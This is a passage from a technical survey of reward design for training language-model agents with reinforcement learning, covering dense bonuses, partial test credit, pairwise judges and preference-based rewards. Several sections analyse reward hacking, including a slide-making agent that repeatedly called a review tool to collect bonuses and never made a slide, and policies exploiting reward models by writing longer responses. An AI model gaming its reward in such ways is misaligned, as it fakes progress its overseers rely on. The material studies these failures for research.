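TextWorld generates text adventure games in which an agent reads a description of a room and types commands such as "open box" to complete a quest. In *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-Turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Wang and Ammanabrolu (2025) trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on simple games, using three versions of TextWorld's built-in reward. The sparse version rewards only the finished quest, while the other two also reward intermediate steps. The density in the table is the average number of steps per reward, so a lower number means more frequent rewards.

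| Reward | Steps per reward | Success with PPO | Success with RLOO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 29% | 29% |
| Sparse | 10.22 | 41% | 35% |
| Medium | 2.89 | 29% | 55% |
| Dense | 1.17 | 58% | 55% |

RLOO has no critic. It samples several attempts at a task and compares each attempt's total reward with the average of the others. Under the sparse reward, all failed attempts have the same total, whereas milestone bonuses give them different totals. The medium reward already does this, so adding more milestones may help little, which would explain why RLOO stays at 55%.

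With PPO, changing the reward changes the values the critic must learn, and the critic's errors directly affect the advantages. This may explain why PPO reacts differently than RLOO does, but not why the medium-density reward did worse than the other two. Wang and Ammanabrolu attribute RLOO's steadiness to its unbiased gradient estimates and recommend choosing the reward density to suit the algorithm.

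Each agent played 100 new games in testing, so each figure has a sampling error of about 5 points, not counting variation between training runs. PPO's drop from 41% to 29% could therefore be partly chance. Its rise to 58% and RLOO's rise from 35% to 55% are harder to explain by chance. The sparse reward was also fairly easy to find here, because the untrained model already completed 29% of the games.

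### Partial credit for passing tests

Reward was much harder to find on SWE-Gym, a collection of real programming tasks such as fixing bugs. Wang and Ammanabrolu trained an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on 90 tasks and tested it on 25 others. They compared four rewards:

| Training reward | Reported success |
|---|---|
| No training | 4% |
| 1 if the code passes every test, otherwise 0 | 4.2% |
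| Score from tests written by CodeRM-8B, a small model | 7.2% |
| Score from tests written by GPT-4.1 | 9.3% |
| Share of the real tests passed | 22% |

The all-or-nothing reward fails because it often gives GRPO no gradient. At a success rate of 4%, all the attempts fail in about 85% of groups of four, so every attempt in the group gets the same reward. Those failed attempts can still be ranked by the share of tests they pass. Using that share as the reward makes it less sparse, but it doesn't arrive any sooner if the tests run only on the finished code.

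The size of the gain is less certain than it appears in the table. Wang and Ammanabrolu call these figures success rates, but they also describe their SWE-Gym measure as the share of the test suite passed. The second description seems more likely, because none of the four trained results corresponds to a whole number of solved tasks out of 25. In that case, the best reward was the same measure used for evaluation, which gave it an advantage over the others.

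Partial credit can also change which policy is best. Suppose one policy always passes nine of ten tests when fixing a bug, and another passes all ten half the time and none otherwise. If the reward is the share of tests passed, the first policy earns more on average, 0.9 to 0.5, even though it never fixes a bug completely. If the reward is all-or-nothing, the second earns more, 0.5 to 0.

The two rewards based on model-written tests did better than the all-or-nothing reward but much worse than partial credit from real tests. Wang and Ammanabrolu therefore advise designers to get frequent rewards by running real tests wherever they can. A model-written test can be wrong, and an agent that satisfies a wrong test moves away from the task.

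### A bonus for every successful tool call

In *SpeechGym*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained an agent that handles customer-service calls by voice, such as requests to change a flight booking. At each step, the agent either speaks to a simulated caller or uses a tool that reads or changes a database. At the end, it earns a reward of 1 if it has met every requirement of the task and 0 otherwise.

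Speech makes this reward very sparse. The untrained model misheard a name, number or similar detail in 32% of spoken attempts but got one wrong in only 2% of attempts at the same tasks in text, and one wrong digit is enough to fail a task. When the model attempted each task four times, the outcomes differed within only 16% of the groups of four.

Fan and colleagues therefore add 0.1 for each successful tool call and subtract 0.1 for each failed one. They illustrate the effect with four failed attempts. The last column shows the advantages GRPO would compute from these totals.

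| Attempt | Outcome reward | Reward with call bonuses | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.30 | +1.18 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.10 | −1.52 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.20 | +0.51 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.10 | −0.17 |

The actual method applies the same normalization to the return-to-go from each turn, with a discount factor of 0.99. The share of groups with a gradient rose from 16% to 99.6%.

As with the bonus for a kettle left in the cart, the normalization gives these small differences about the same weight as real successes. When no attempt in a group succeeds, the policy therefore learns only to make more calls that work. This helps as long as such calls tend to lead to solved tasks.

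Extra successful calls can be farmed, at least in principle. A tool that only reads the database leaves it unchanged, so the agent can repeat the same lookup and earn 0.1 each time. If the return-to-go is $G$, inserting one lookup changes it to

$$0.1 + 0.99\,G,$$

which is larger whenever $G$ is below 10. An attempt has at most 50 steps, so $G$ never gets that high. The best policy under this reward would fill its spare steps with lookups and finish the task just before time runs out. Fifty lookups on their own return almost 4, while solving the task adds at most 1. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the bonus is not potential-based.

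The trained agent shows no sign of repeated lookups, which would normally have increased the token count. On τ-Voice, a separately built test with different simulated callers, success rose from 24% to 53%, while the average number of turns fell from 26 to 24 and the number of tokens fell by 5%. The share of tasks in which the agent got stuck repeating a failing call also fell, from 14% to 5%, as expected from a penalty on failed calls.

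This is good evidence that the agent was not repeating lookups to collect the bonus when training stopped, but it could still learn to do so with longer training. Rewarding each distinct lookup only once would prevent this. The 29-point gain is also measured against an untrained model, so it includes everything the outcome reward contributed.

### Rewarding each change in a quality score

Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam (2026), in *Learning to Present*, found an agent that did fall into a loop of safe calls. Their agent makes slide presentations with 14 tools, which search the web, write an outline, create slides, review the deck and so on. A quality score $Q$ between 0 and 1 combines six ratings of the deck. Some are simple checks, such as whether every slide has a title, and others come from a language model that judges the design. After each tool call, the agent's reward is

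$$r = (Q_{\text{new}} - Q_{\text{old}}) + r_{\text{action}},$$

where $r_{\text{action}}$ is 0.01 for a successful call, −0.02 for a failed one and 0.1 for successfully finalizing the deck.

Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam describe this as potential-based shaping with $\Phi = Q$ and claim policy invariance. The action reward alone rules that out, because it grows with every successful call, including calls that change nothing.

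If $\gamma = 1$, the changes in quality have the form of potential-based shaping, except at the end. They add up to $Q_{\text{final}} - Q_{\text{start}}$. If the terminal potential were zero, the agent would lose $Q_{\text{final}}$ at the end, and these changes would give it no reason to make a good deck.

The final score is therefore the objective itself, and the step rewards spread it across the episode. This is a sensible way to make the reward less delayed, and without the action reward it would favor the same policies as a single reward of $Q_{\text{final}}$ at the end. But the policy-invariance theorem does not guarantee that $Q$ is a good measure of what people want from a presentation.

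Average quality rose from 0.544 for the untrained model to 0.724 after 200 training steps, then fell to zero by step 300. By step 1,000, the agent used all 35 turns to call the tool that reviews the deck and never made a slide. That tool reports success even when there is nothing to review, so the agent still collected 35 × 0.01 = 0.35 in reward.

Under the same reward, an agent that makes a deck with a score of 0.724 in 22 turns, without a failed call, earns just over 1, which is more than the loop earns. The agent still learned the loop because it was safer than creating slides, where calls can fail. The GRPO updates used a reward of −1 for a failed call and −2 for output that the program could not read.

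The training record supports this explanation. The average reward rose from about −0.95 in the first 100 steps to around −0.1 after step 500, while the highest reward stayed at zero in the later stages. A harmless call that leaves the deck unchanged earns zero, so avoiding penalties probably contributed more to the collapse than the 0.01 bonus did.

Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam blame the bonus, along with two training choices. They used groups of only two attempts. Unless the two tie, their advantages are always +1 and −1, so a harmless call that beats a failed one gets as much credit as a large improvement to the deck. They also left out the usual penalty for moving away from the original model. For future agents, they suggest penalizing calls to tools that only report status, or giving less reward each time the agent repeats them.

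### Exploring with one reward and learning from another

A bonus may lead the agent to useful attempts even when it is a bad objective. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *RSPO*, use this by separating the reward that guides exploration from the reward that trains the final policy. Their method, reward-swap policy optimization, repeats four steps:

1. Copy the current policy and train the copy for three updates on the dense reward.
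2. Have the copy attempt some tasks, then replace the dense rewards of these attempts with the outcome reward.
3. Train the original policy for three updates on the outcome reward. The copy's attempts make up an eighth of each batch, starting with the most successful, and the policy's own attempts make up the rest.
4. Discard the copy and its attempts, and start again from the updated policy.

An attempt that collects many bonuses and then fails counts as a failure in step 3, so the final policy gains nothing from farming bonuses. In the experiments, the dense reward came from a model that Liu and colleagues trained to divide the outcome among the steps, rather than from hand-set bonuses, but they note that the method could also use other dense rewards.

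The experiments used WebShop, a simulated shopping site, and ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks such as heating an apple and putting it in the fridge. Training on the dense reward alone raised success on WebShop at first and then lowered it, although the dense reward kept rising. The table shows average success over three training runs, without and with the swap. GiGPO extends GRPO by also comparing actions that different attempts took in the same state.

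| Algorithm | ALFWorld, 1.5B model | WebShop, 1.5B model | ALFWorld, 7B model | WebShop, 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 69.0% → 74.7% | 65.1% → 70.6% | 78.4% → 80.2% | 68.5% → 75.0% |
| GiGPO | 88.8% → 90.4% | 67.4% → 75.3% | 92.4% → 95.3% | 75.3% → 77.3% |
| PPO | 68.0% → 76.6% | 57.3% → 69.3% | 80.7% → 83.1% | 70.6% → 74.0% |

All twelve averages rise, but the method also uses more computation. Liu and colleagues give the swap and plain GRPO the same amount of data in each update of the final policy, but they don't count the computation used to train the copy. Under their settings, three counted updates take 896 attempts with the swap and 384 with plain GRPO.

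The extra attempts alone do not seem to explain the gain. When the researchers trained the copy on the outcome reward instead, the small GRPO model solved 64.1% of WebShop tasks, about the same as with plain GRPO and below the full method's 70.6%. With three runs each and a spread of more than 4 points, this comparison is only suggestive.

The gain disappears if the copy follows the dense reward for too long. In a separate set of WebShop runs, plain GRPO reached 61.7%. The swap reached 66.4% with three updates per round, but did no better than plain GRPO with five or ten. Strong random noise in the dense reward also removed the gain. The method works only if the copy sometimes succeeds, because swapping the rewards of failed attempts only produces zeros.

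### Bonuses that follow the task's dependencies

In *Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to match the bonus more closely to the task. Suppose an agent has to buy a lotion of a given size and scent below a given price. Choosing the right size is of little use if the product is a body wash, but the price may still be within the limit. Their method, DARS, represents this as a graph in which product type is a prerequisite for size and scent, and price is independent.

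After each attempt, a language model reads the full record, including the outcome, and marks which steps met, broke or repaired each condition. It gives no scores. A fixed formula turns the marks into a potential for $M$ conditions:

$$\Phi = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} S_i\, w_i, \qquad w_i = e^{-\lambda d_i}.$$

Here $S_i$ is 1 if condition $i$ is met and 0 otherwise, and $d_i$ is the number of links to its nearest broken prerequisite. If condition $i$ has no broken prerequisite, $w_i$ is 1. At each step, the agent receives the change in $\Phi$ as a reward, which Chen and colleagues usually limit to between −0.3 and 0.3.

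When the agent meets all four conditions, $\Phi$ is 1. If it switches to the body wash, the product type no longer matches. With $\lambda = 1$, size and scent now count for 0.37 each, the price still counts in full, and $\Phi$ falls to (0 + 0.37 + 0.37 + 1)/4 = 0.43. Going back to the lotion restores $\Phi$ to 1 if the earlier choices are still valid. The agent gets no reward for meeting the same condition twice, so it can't accumulate reward by repeating lookups.

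The cap creates a different loop. Under the rules for WebShop, leaving a product page without buying cancels the options the agent has chosen there. If the agent leaves after choosing size and scent, $\Phi$ falls by 0.5, but the cap limits the agent's loss to 0.3. The agent can then choose the two options again, one at a time, and earn 0.25 for each. It gains 0.2 every round, much like taking the kettle out of the cart and putting it back. Chen and colleagues removed the cap in some WebShop runs. They point out that capping and discounting can stop the rewards from canceling, and do not claim policy invariance.

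GiGPO with DARS uses the new rewards only to compare actions from the same state. It still compares whole attempts by their outcomes. On ALFWorld, adding DARS for the same number of training steps, the small model's success rate rose from 86.9% to 96.9%, while the 7B model, already at 98.1%, reached 98.6%. Each result comes from a single training run, so part of the ten-point gain may be luck.

The WebShop results suggest that DARS mainly speeds up learning. In one pair of runs with the small model, DARS led GiGPO by five points at step 150, but GiGPO caught up by step 200. A 7B agent that had reached 84.3% with GiGPO rose to 88.5% after further training with DARS, but this was only 1.5 points higher than after the same amount of further training with GiGPO.

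The discount for broken prerequisites changed the rewards in only 2% to 12% of attempts, but removing it lowered the small model's success on ALFWorld from 92.0% to 86.0%. Removing it means setting $\lambda = 0$, which gives full credit to work that rests on a mistake. Giving such work no credit was even worse. In a separate comparison, success was 94.3% with $\lambda = 0.5$, 90.2% without the discount and 84.2% with no credit.

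The graph also has to match the task. When Chen and colleagues replaced the WebShop graph with a simple chain, success fell from 63.2% to 49.0%. In a chain, a mistake about the product reduces the credit for every later condition, even those that don't depend on the product.

Rewarding genuine progress can still conflict with finishing the task. On questions that require searching for evidence, an agent trained with only the graph rewards eventually kept searching without answering. Training with only a separate set of rewards for committing to an answer made the agent stop searching. With both, it answered 41.6% of new questions correctly, compared with 39.5% for GiGPO.

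## Pairwise comparisons and margins as rewards

A designer who sets fixed bonuses has to decide how much each event is worth. Picking the better of two attempts at a task is often easier, and people and language models can do it without a calibrated scale. Some methods, such as iStar, use comparisons between rollouts to learn rewards for single steps. The methods below judge a finished response or a whole rollout. They can make the reward less sparse, because two failed attempts can get different scores, but the reward still arrives at the end.

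### The Bradley–Terry model

A comparison produces a winner, and reinforcement learning needs a number. The usual link between the two is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Müller and Kudenko used it to score camera images. Here every response gets a score $r$, and the probability of a preference depends on the difference:

$$P(A \succ B) = \operatorname{sigmoid}(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}.$$

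If response A scores 2 and response B scores 1, a judge should prefer A 73% of the time. If the difference is 3, this rises to 95%. Developers fit a reward model by collecting pairs of a chosen response $c$ and a rejected response $d$, and minimizing $-\log \operatorname{sigmoid}(r_c - r_d)$. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that the finished model scores each response by itself, even though it was trained on pairs.

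Scores of 102 and 101 also give 73%. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, note that the loss therefore determines the reward only up to an added constant, which in their theorem can differ from prompt to prompt. A reward model could add 100 to the score of every response to the kettle request and nothing to the scores for another request, and fit the comparisons equally well. So a score of 7 on one task and 5 on another doesn't show that the first response is better.

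This hardly matters for GRPO. Four attempts with scores of 1, 2, 3 and 6 have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1.87, so their advantages are −1.07, −0.53, 0 and +1.60. Adding 100 to each score leaves the advantages unchanged, because subtracting the group mean removes the constant, just as it removed the potential of the starting state. PPO has no group mean, so its critic has to learn the constant for each task.

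GRPO also removes the scores' scale, as it did with the small bonuses for tool calls. Scores of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.06 give the same four advantages, apart from the effect of the small stabilizing constant.

### Margins in the reward model's loss

Annotators often record how much better the chosen response is, and the plain loss throws this away. *Llama 2* (2023), which describes a family of language models from Meta, adds a margin $m$ to the loss:

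$$-\log \operatorname{sigmoid}(r_c - r_d - m).$$

("Margin" also refers to the score difference $r_c - r_d$ itself.) If an annotator rated the responses 5 and 2, $m$ could be 3. Without the margin, a score difference of 3 would give a loss of 0.05, leaving little for training to correct. With the margin, the loss is 0.69 and falls to 0.05 only when the difference reaches 6. *UltraFeedback* (2023) also sets $m$ to the difference between the ratings, but rescales it to at most 1 because its datasets use different rating scales.

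In Meta's tests, the margin made the reward model more accurate on pairs that annotators considered clearly different, and a larger margin helped more. It also pushed the scores towards two extremes, which is a drawback if a policy later trains on them. Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that its benefit diminished as the amount of data grew. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, margins have not become standard. Instead of changing the loss, developers can also choose the training pairs more carefully.

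### When fitting differences helps

Sometimes every response already has a numerical score, and the developer can choose whether to fit the scores or their differences. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, compare the two. They assume that the true reward of response $a$ to prompt $x$ is

$$r^*(x,a) = f^*(x,a) + b^*(x),$$

where the reward model can represent $f^*$ but perhaps not $b^*$, a part that depends only on the prompt.

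Suppose a lenient rater scores responses to one prompt, a strict rater scores responses to another, and both give one extra point for citing a source. The lenient rater gives 9 to one response with a source and 8 to each of three without. The strict rater gives 3 to each of three responses with a source and 2 to one without. A simple model that predicts scores only from whether a response cites a source learns the averages, 4.5 with a source and 6.5 without, so it scores responses with a source two points lower. Within each prompt, responses with a source score one point higher, and a model fit to these differences learns the correct one-point gain.

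The data in the theorem consist of $N_x$ prompts with $N_a$ sampled responses each, or $N = N_x N_a$ in total. The theorem bounds the mean squared error after subtracting each prompt's average, which is also the part that matters to GRPO. For a finite set $\mathcal{F}$ of candidate reward functions, with probability at least $1-\delta$ and up to constant factors, the bounds are

$$\text{scores: } \ \varepsilon + \left(\frac{F^2 + F R_{\max}}{N_x} + \frac{\sigma^2}{N}\right)\log\frac{|\mathcal{F}|}{\delta}, \qquad \text{differences: } \ \left(\frac{F^2}{N_x} + \frac{\sigma^2 + F R_{\max}}{N}\right)\log\frac{|\mathcal{F}|}{\delta}.$$

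Here $F$ is the largest value any candidate can give, $R_{\max}$ bounds the observed scores, and $\sigma^2$ bounds the variance of the noise. The term $\varepsilon$ is the squared error of the best candidate, which remains because no candidate can represent $b^*$. Fitting differences removes $\varepsilon$ and divides the term with $R_{\max}$ by the number of responses instead of the number of prompts. With eight responses to each of 1,000 prompts, the divisor is 8,000 instead of 1,000. The term $F^2/N_x$ stays in both bounds because more responses to the same prompts give little information about new prompts.

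These are upper bounds, so a smaller bound doesn't prove a smaller error. Lee and colleagues therefore construct a task on which a model fitted to scores picks worse responses no matter how many prompts it is trained on, while a model fitted to differences almost always picks the best one.

For linear reward models, neither fitting absolute scores nor fitting differences between responses is always better. If the responses to each prompt are nearly alike, their differences contain little information, and absolute scores can be more useful. In a simulation with 200 prompts and eight responses each, fitting scores without a prompt-only term picked better responses in all eight instances at every nonzero rate of informative comparisons. Fitting differences became the better choice when such comparisons were rare and the prompt-only term grew.

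Another experiment tested linear models on the internal representations of a small Llama model, with scores from three existing reward models. With at least 64 scored responses per prompt, fitting differences led to better choices on new prompts. With 512, it reduced the average loss from picking a response other than the best by 10%, 13% and 24% for the three reward models. Most GRPO training uses groups of eight, well below that range. The theory covers only squared differences, so the question remains open for the Bradley–Terry loss.

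### Counting wins in a group

Some reward models write out a comparison of two responses and end with "A" or "B". Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) call these generative reward models in *RRC*. They found that these models ranked responses much better than models that output a score, but most of that advantage disappeared when a policy was trained on their judgments.

Earlier methods used a model to compare each response with one reference response, and took the model's probability of writing the token "A" as the reward. But a model that has just argued for A is almost certain to write "A", so the reward hardly distinguishes a slightly better response from a far better one. In a related test, a generative model judged single responses, and 88% of its probabilities were below 0.1 or above 0.9.

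Ranking-based reward construction (RRC) gives a response a reward of 0.1 for each pairwise comparison it wins. In one version, the judge compares every pair of responses in a GRPO group. In the other, it compares each response with a fixed set of anchor responses that a reference policy generated before training.

Wang and colleagues require such a reward to be higher for better responses, with differences in reward proportional to differences in quality. Proportionality matters because GRPO only shifts and rescales the rewards by common amounts, so any disproportion in the gaps between rewards carries over to the advantages.

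In this example, the judge correctly ranks four responses, of which three are good and almost equal and one is bad. The numbers of anchors they beat are plausible values.

| Response | True quality | Wins in the group | Advantage | Anchors beaten, out of 8 | Advantage | Advantage from true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9.0 | 3 | +1.34 | 7 | +0.69 | +0.61 |
| B | 8.9 | 2 | +0.45 | 7 | +0.69 | +0.58 |
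| C | 8.8 | 1 | −0.45 | 6 | +0.34 | +0.55 |
| D | 1.0 | 0 | −1.34 | 0 | −1.71 | −1.73 |

Counting wins within the group makes response C less likely, even though C is nearly as good as A. Comparing responses with the anchors avoids this because many anchors lie between C and D in quality and few lie between A and C.

Wang and colleagues argue that win counts also reflect the size of the gap between responses, since a much better response beats more competitors. That holds on average over many groups, but within a single group of four, any consistent ranking without ties gives 3, 2, 1 and 0 wins, however large the gaps are.

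The policy, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, was trained using GRPO with groups of eight responses. AlpacaEval 2 measures how often a judge prefers the policy's responses to GPT-4's, and MATH-500 checks final answers. In "voting", the judge repeats each comparison eight times and the majority decides.

| Reward, from an 8B reward model | AlpacaEval 2 | MATH-500 | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for each response | 33.2% | 42.0% | 8.2 hours |
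| Probability of the preferred token | 35.8% | 41.2% | 10.5 hours |
| Wins in the group | 38.7% | 46.4% | 13.2 hours |
| Wins in the group, with voting | 40.0% | 47.4% | 15.2 hours |
| Anchors beaten | 39.4% | 47.8% | 10.6 hours |
| Anchors beaten, with voting | 41.3% | 48.6% | 11.8 hours |

The MATH-500 gains are more convincing because that benchmark doesn't depend on a judge's preferences. Extra computation doesn't explain the improvement. With a smaller reward model and the same number of judgments, averaging the token probabilities reached 30.1% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 36.4% for counting wins in the group.

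Anchors save comparisons only when there are fewer than about half as many anchors as responses. Comparing eight responses with one another takes 28 comparisons, while comparing each of them with eight anchors takes 64. The paper presents anchors as a way to save comparisons, but the better case for them is that they stay fixed during training and can show the size of a gap.

### Ranking failed attempts at a software task

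RRC has no outcome reward, so the judge's preferences are the whole objective. For software agents, tests already determine which attempts succeed. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (Wu, Zhao et al., 2026) uses comparisons only to separate attempts with the same test result. Its method, Behavioral Self-Rewarding (BSR), uses the current policy as the judge.

For each task, the policy makes eight attempts and the tests give each a reward of 0 or 1. BSR then computes a small extra reward:

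1. **Separate the outcomes.** The judge compares failures only with failures and successes only with successes, so it can't rank a convincing failure above a success. In the main experiments it compares only failures.
2. **Compare pairs.** The judge sees the task, a correct reference patch, and the commands and results of two attempts, without the agent's reasoning. It names the better one and calls its preference slight, clear or strong, which counts as a weight $\alpha$ of 1, 2 or 3. Among eight failures, a tournament schedule needs 20 comparisons instead of 28.
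3. **Fit scores.** BSR chooses scores $s$ that minimize $$-\sum_{\text{comparisons}} \alpha \log \operatorname{sigmoid}(s_{\text{winner}} - s_{\text{loser}}) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i s_i^2.$$ The last term keeps the scores finite. Without it, an attempt that won all its comparisons would fit best with an infinite score.
4. **Normalize.** Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives $z_i$, which prevents tasks with widely spread scores from dominating.
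5. **Apply a dead zone.** Any attempt with $|z_i| \le 0.5$ gets no extra reward, so that small and probably accidental differences have no effect. For the others, $$u_i = \operatorname{sign}(z_i)\tanh\left(\frac{|z_i| - 0.5}{0.5}\right),$$ which also limits the effect of outliers.
6. **Center and bound.** BSR subtracts the average $u$ of the attempts outside the dead zone, so that the extra rewards add up to zero and failures as a group gain nothing. It then rescales the results so that the largest is 1 in size, and multiplies by 0.15. A failure can earn at most 0.15, well below the 1 for a success.

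Suppose four attempts fail and step 3 gives them scores of 1.2, 0.3, −0.2 and −1.3.

| Attempt | Score | $z$ | $u$ | Extra reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.15 | 0.86 | +0.15 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.29 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | −0.2 | −0.19 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −1.3 | −1.25 | −0.90 | −0.15 |

GRPO would give attempts 1 and 4 advantages of +1.41 and −1.41, so the bound of 0.15 would have little effect in groups without a success. In their experiments, Wu and colleagues instead subtract the average reward of the other attempts and don't divide by the standard deviation. This gives advantages of +0.2 and −0.2, compared with +1 for a single success among four attempts.

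Combining steps 5 and 6 has a flaw. If only one attempt lies outside the dead zone, subtracting the average leaves it with zero, however much it stands out. Centering can also give a better attempt a lower reward than worse ones. For example, suppose eight failures have $z$ values of 2.21, 0.79 and six times −0.5. Only the first two lie outside the dead zone, and centering gives them +0.15 and −0.15. The second-best attempt then earns less than the six worse ones, which get 0. This reversal requires an unusually lopsided group, and centering all eight attempts would avoid it.

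The bound also doesn't guarantee that training favors approaches that succeed. Every success earns more than every failure, but training favors the approach with the higher average reward. Suppose one approach always fails and earns +0.15 each time, while another earns 1 when it succeeds, which is 20% of the time, and −0.15 otherwise. The second averages 0.2 − 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.08, so training favors the first. BSR avoids this only as long as the judge tends to score failures higher when they come close to a solution.

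The method gave modest gains. The table compares it with training on the tests alone for two Qwen3 models. SWE-bench Verified has 500 real software issues, SWE-bench-Live Lite has 300, and Terminal-Bench 2.1 has 89 command-line tasks.

| Model and training steps | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench-Live Lite | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14B, 270 steps | 31.0% → 33.2% | 7.1% → 8.7% | 7.1% → 7.9% |
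| 14B, 400 steps | 32.1% → 34.7% | 6.3% → 8.1% | 6.7% → 8.2% |
| 32B, 270 steps | 34.4% → 35.5% | 7.7% → 8.6% | 4.9% → 5.6% |

All nine figures rise, although the smallest gain on Terminal-Bench is two extra successes in 267 attempts. The averages cover three evaluation runs per trained model, with a spread of up to 1.7 points on SWE-bench Verified. They don't show how much results vary between training runs.

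Judging made training about 20% slower, so 270 steps with BSR took as long as roughly 324 without it. Those 270 steps still scored higher than 400 steps on the tests alone (33.2% against 32.1%). Random rewards of the same size gave 30.9%, no better than the tests alone, so the gain depends on the ranking. Ranking the successes as well gave 33.1% and required more comparisons. Removing the dead zone and the tanh function lowered the result to 32.0%, so together they helped despite the flaw in how the dead zone and centering interact.

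Wu and colleagues also tried grading each attempt separately against a list of criteria, and scoring the whole group at once. Neither method clearly helped in preliminary tests, and the team didn't tune either one further.

### Bounding the margin over a reference response

"Shaping" has another meaning in work on reward models. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, use it for passing a reward model's score through a function before training. If $r$ is the score of the policy's response and $r_{\text{ref}}$ that of a response from the starting model, the reward is

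$$r_{\text{RL}} = \operatorname{sigmoid}(r - r_{\text{ref}}).$$

Under the Bradley–Terry model this is the probability that the response would beat the reference, hence the method's name, Preference as Reward (PAR).

Reward shaping in the sense of $R + F$ adds a second reward, often at intermediate steps. PAR instead replaces the only reward with a function of it that still arrives at the end, so rewards remain just as sparse and delayed. PAR is meant to weaken the incentive to chase extreme scores, which are often errors of the reward model. Raising the margin over the reference from 0 to 1 increases the reward from 0.50 to 0.73, but raising it from 5 to 10 adds less than 0.01.

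The sigmoid function is increasing, so the response with the highest score still gets the highest reward. But the sigmoid can change which of two policies does better on average. A policy that always beats the reference by 1 gets a reward of 0.73. One that beats it by 6 half the time and loses by 2 otherwise has a higher average margin, 2, but a lower average reward, 0.56.

Fu and colleagues trained Gemma2-2B with PPO on about 33,000 prompts. After one pass through the data, a judge preferred the policy trained on the raw score to the starting model in 0.1% of cases, after correction for length. That policy's responses had more than doubled in length, and the reward model's score had kept rising. With PAR the win rate was 70.8%. Rescaling the score to between 0 and 1 by its running minimum and maximum gave a win rate of 67.0%. Clipping the score to within one standard deviation of its running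 mean gave a win rate of 0%, probably because those limits rise along with the policy's scores.

On a second dataset, training with the raw score collapsed for Gemma2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B but not for Qwen3-4B, while training with PAR stayed stable for all three. PAR mainly prevents deterioration late in training. Fu and colleagues report that it has only a limited effect on the best checkpoint, so a developer who stops training at the right moment gains less from it.

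They also found a smaller effect with GRPO, which fits their view that PAR mostly helps the critic. GRPO's normalization offers another reason. Four responses that beat the reference by 5, 6, 7 and 8 get PAR rewards between 0.993 and 1.000, which GRPO turns into advantages of −1.64, +0.05, +0.68 and +0.91. This restores the spread that the sigmoid had compressed, but not the even spacing.

### Cycles, biased judges and bad groups

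The Bradley–Terry model assumes that preferences are consistent, but real judges sometimes prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. A Bradley–Terry fit treats such a cycle as a three-way tie if it is evenly balanced. If all three responses also beat D, counting wins gives A, B and C two each and D none. RRC's version with voting breaks the cycle by keeping the clearest preferences. If eight votes split 8–0 for A over B, 7–1 for B over C and 5–3 for C over A, it drops the last result and ranks the responses A, B, C, D. Dropping that result, which had a margin of only two votes, lowers C's advantage from +0.58 to −0.45. The adjustment still raised results on AlpacaEval 2 by 0.6 and 1.9 points with the two sizes of reward model.

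Cycles can also keep training from settling. If the policy nearly always writes A, an occasional C wins all its comparisons and becomes more common, until B starts to beat it. Fixed anchors prevent this, because a response's reward no longer depends on what else the policy writes.

RRC and BSR both show the two responses in random order, which turns a judge's preference for one position into noise, as with the robot images. Randomizing doesn't help against a preference for long or confident responses, because it favors those responses in either position. BSR instructs the judge to ignore style and confidence, but Wu and colleagues don't test separately whether the judge does so.

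A policy that judges its own outputs may also miss its own mistakes. In tests of 200 comparisons each, BSR's judge agreed only moderately with Kimi K2.5, a model from another developer. The agreement score was mostly between 0.6 and 0.7, compared with about 0.5 for guessing, and it fell somewhat late in training. The reference patch probably makes the judge more reliable but limits the method to tasks with a known solution.

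Pairwise comparisons don't measure absolute quality. Four terrible responses get 3, 2, 1 and 0 wins, just like four excellent ones, and GRPO reinforces the best terrible response as strongly as the best excellent one. Absolute scores alone would not prevent this, since GRPO subtracts the group's average, but a developer could use them to skip a bad group or reduce its weight. Anchors have some of this effect, because if all four responses lose to every anchor, they all get 0 and the policy learns nothing from them. The policy also learns nothing when all four beat every anchor, so it needs stronger anchors once it improves enough.

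## Step rewards read from model probabilities: iStar and ADRS

A language model trained on preferences between finished rollouts becomes more likely to write some steps and less likely to write others. The size of each change can serve as a reward for that step, even though the preferences themselves don't show which steps made one rollout better than the other. iStar trains a second model in this way alongside the policy. ADRS uses the policy itself instead of a second model, and measures how probable the policy's own words are after it has read advice about the task.

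### The reward inside a preference-trained model

The idea comes from direct preference optimization (DPO), a way to train language models on human preferences without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the usual goal, which is to raise the reward $r(x,y)$ of a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ while a penalty of strength $\beta$ keeps the policy close to a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The best policy under this goal is

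$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{Z(x)},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

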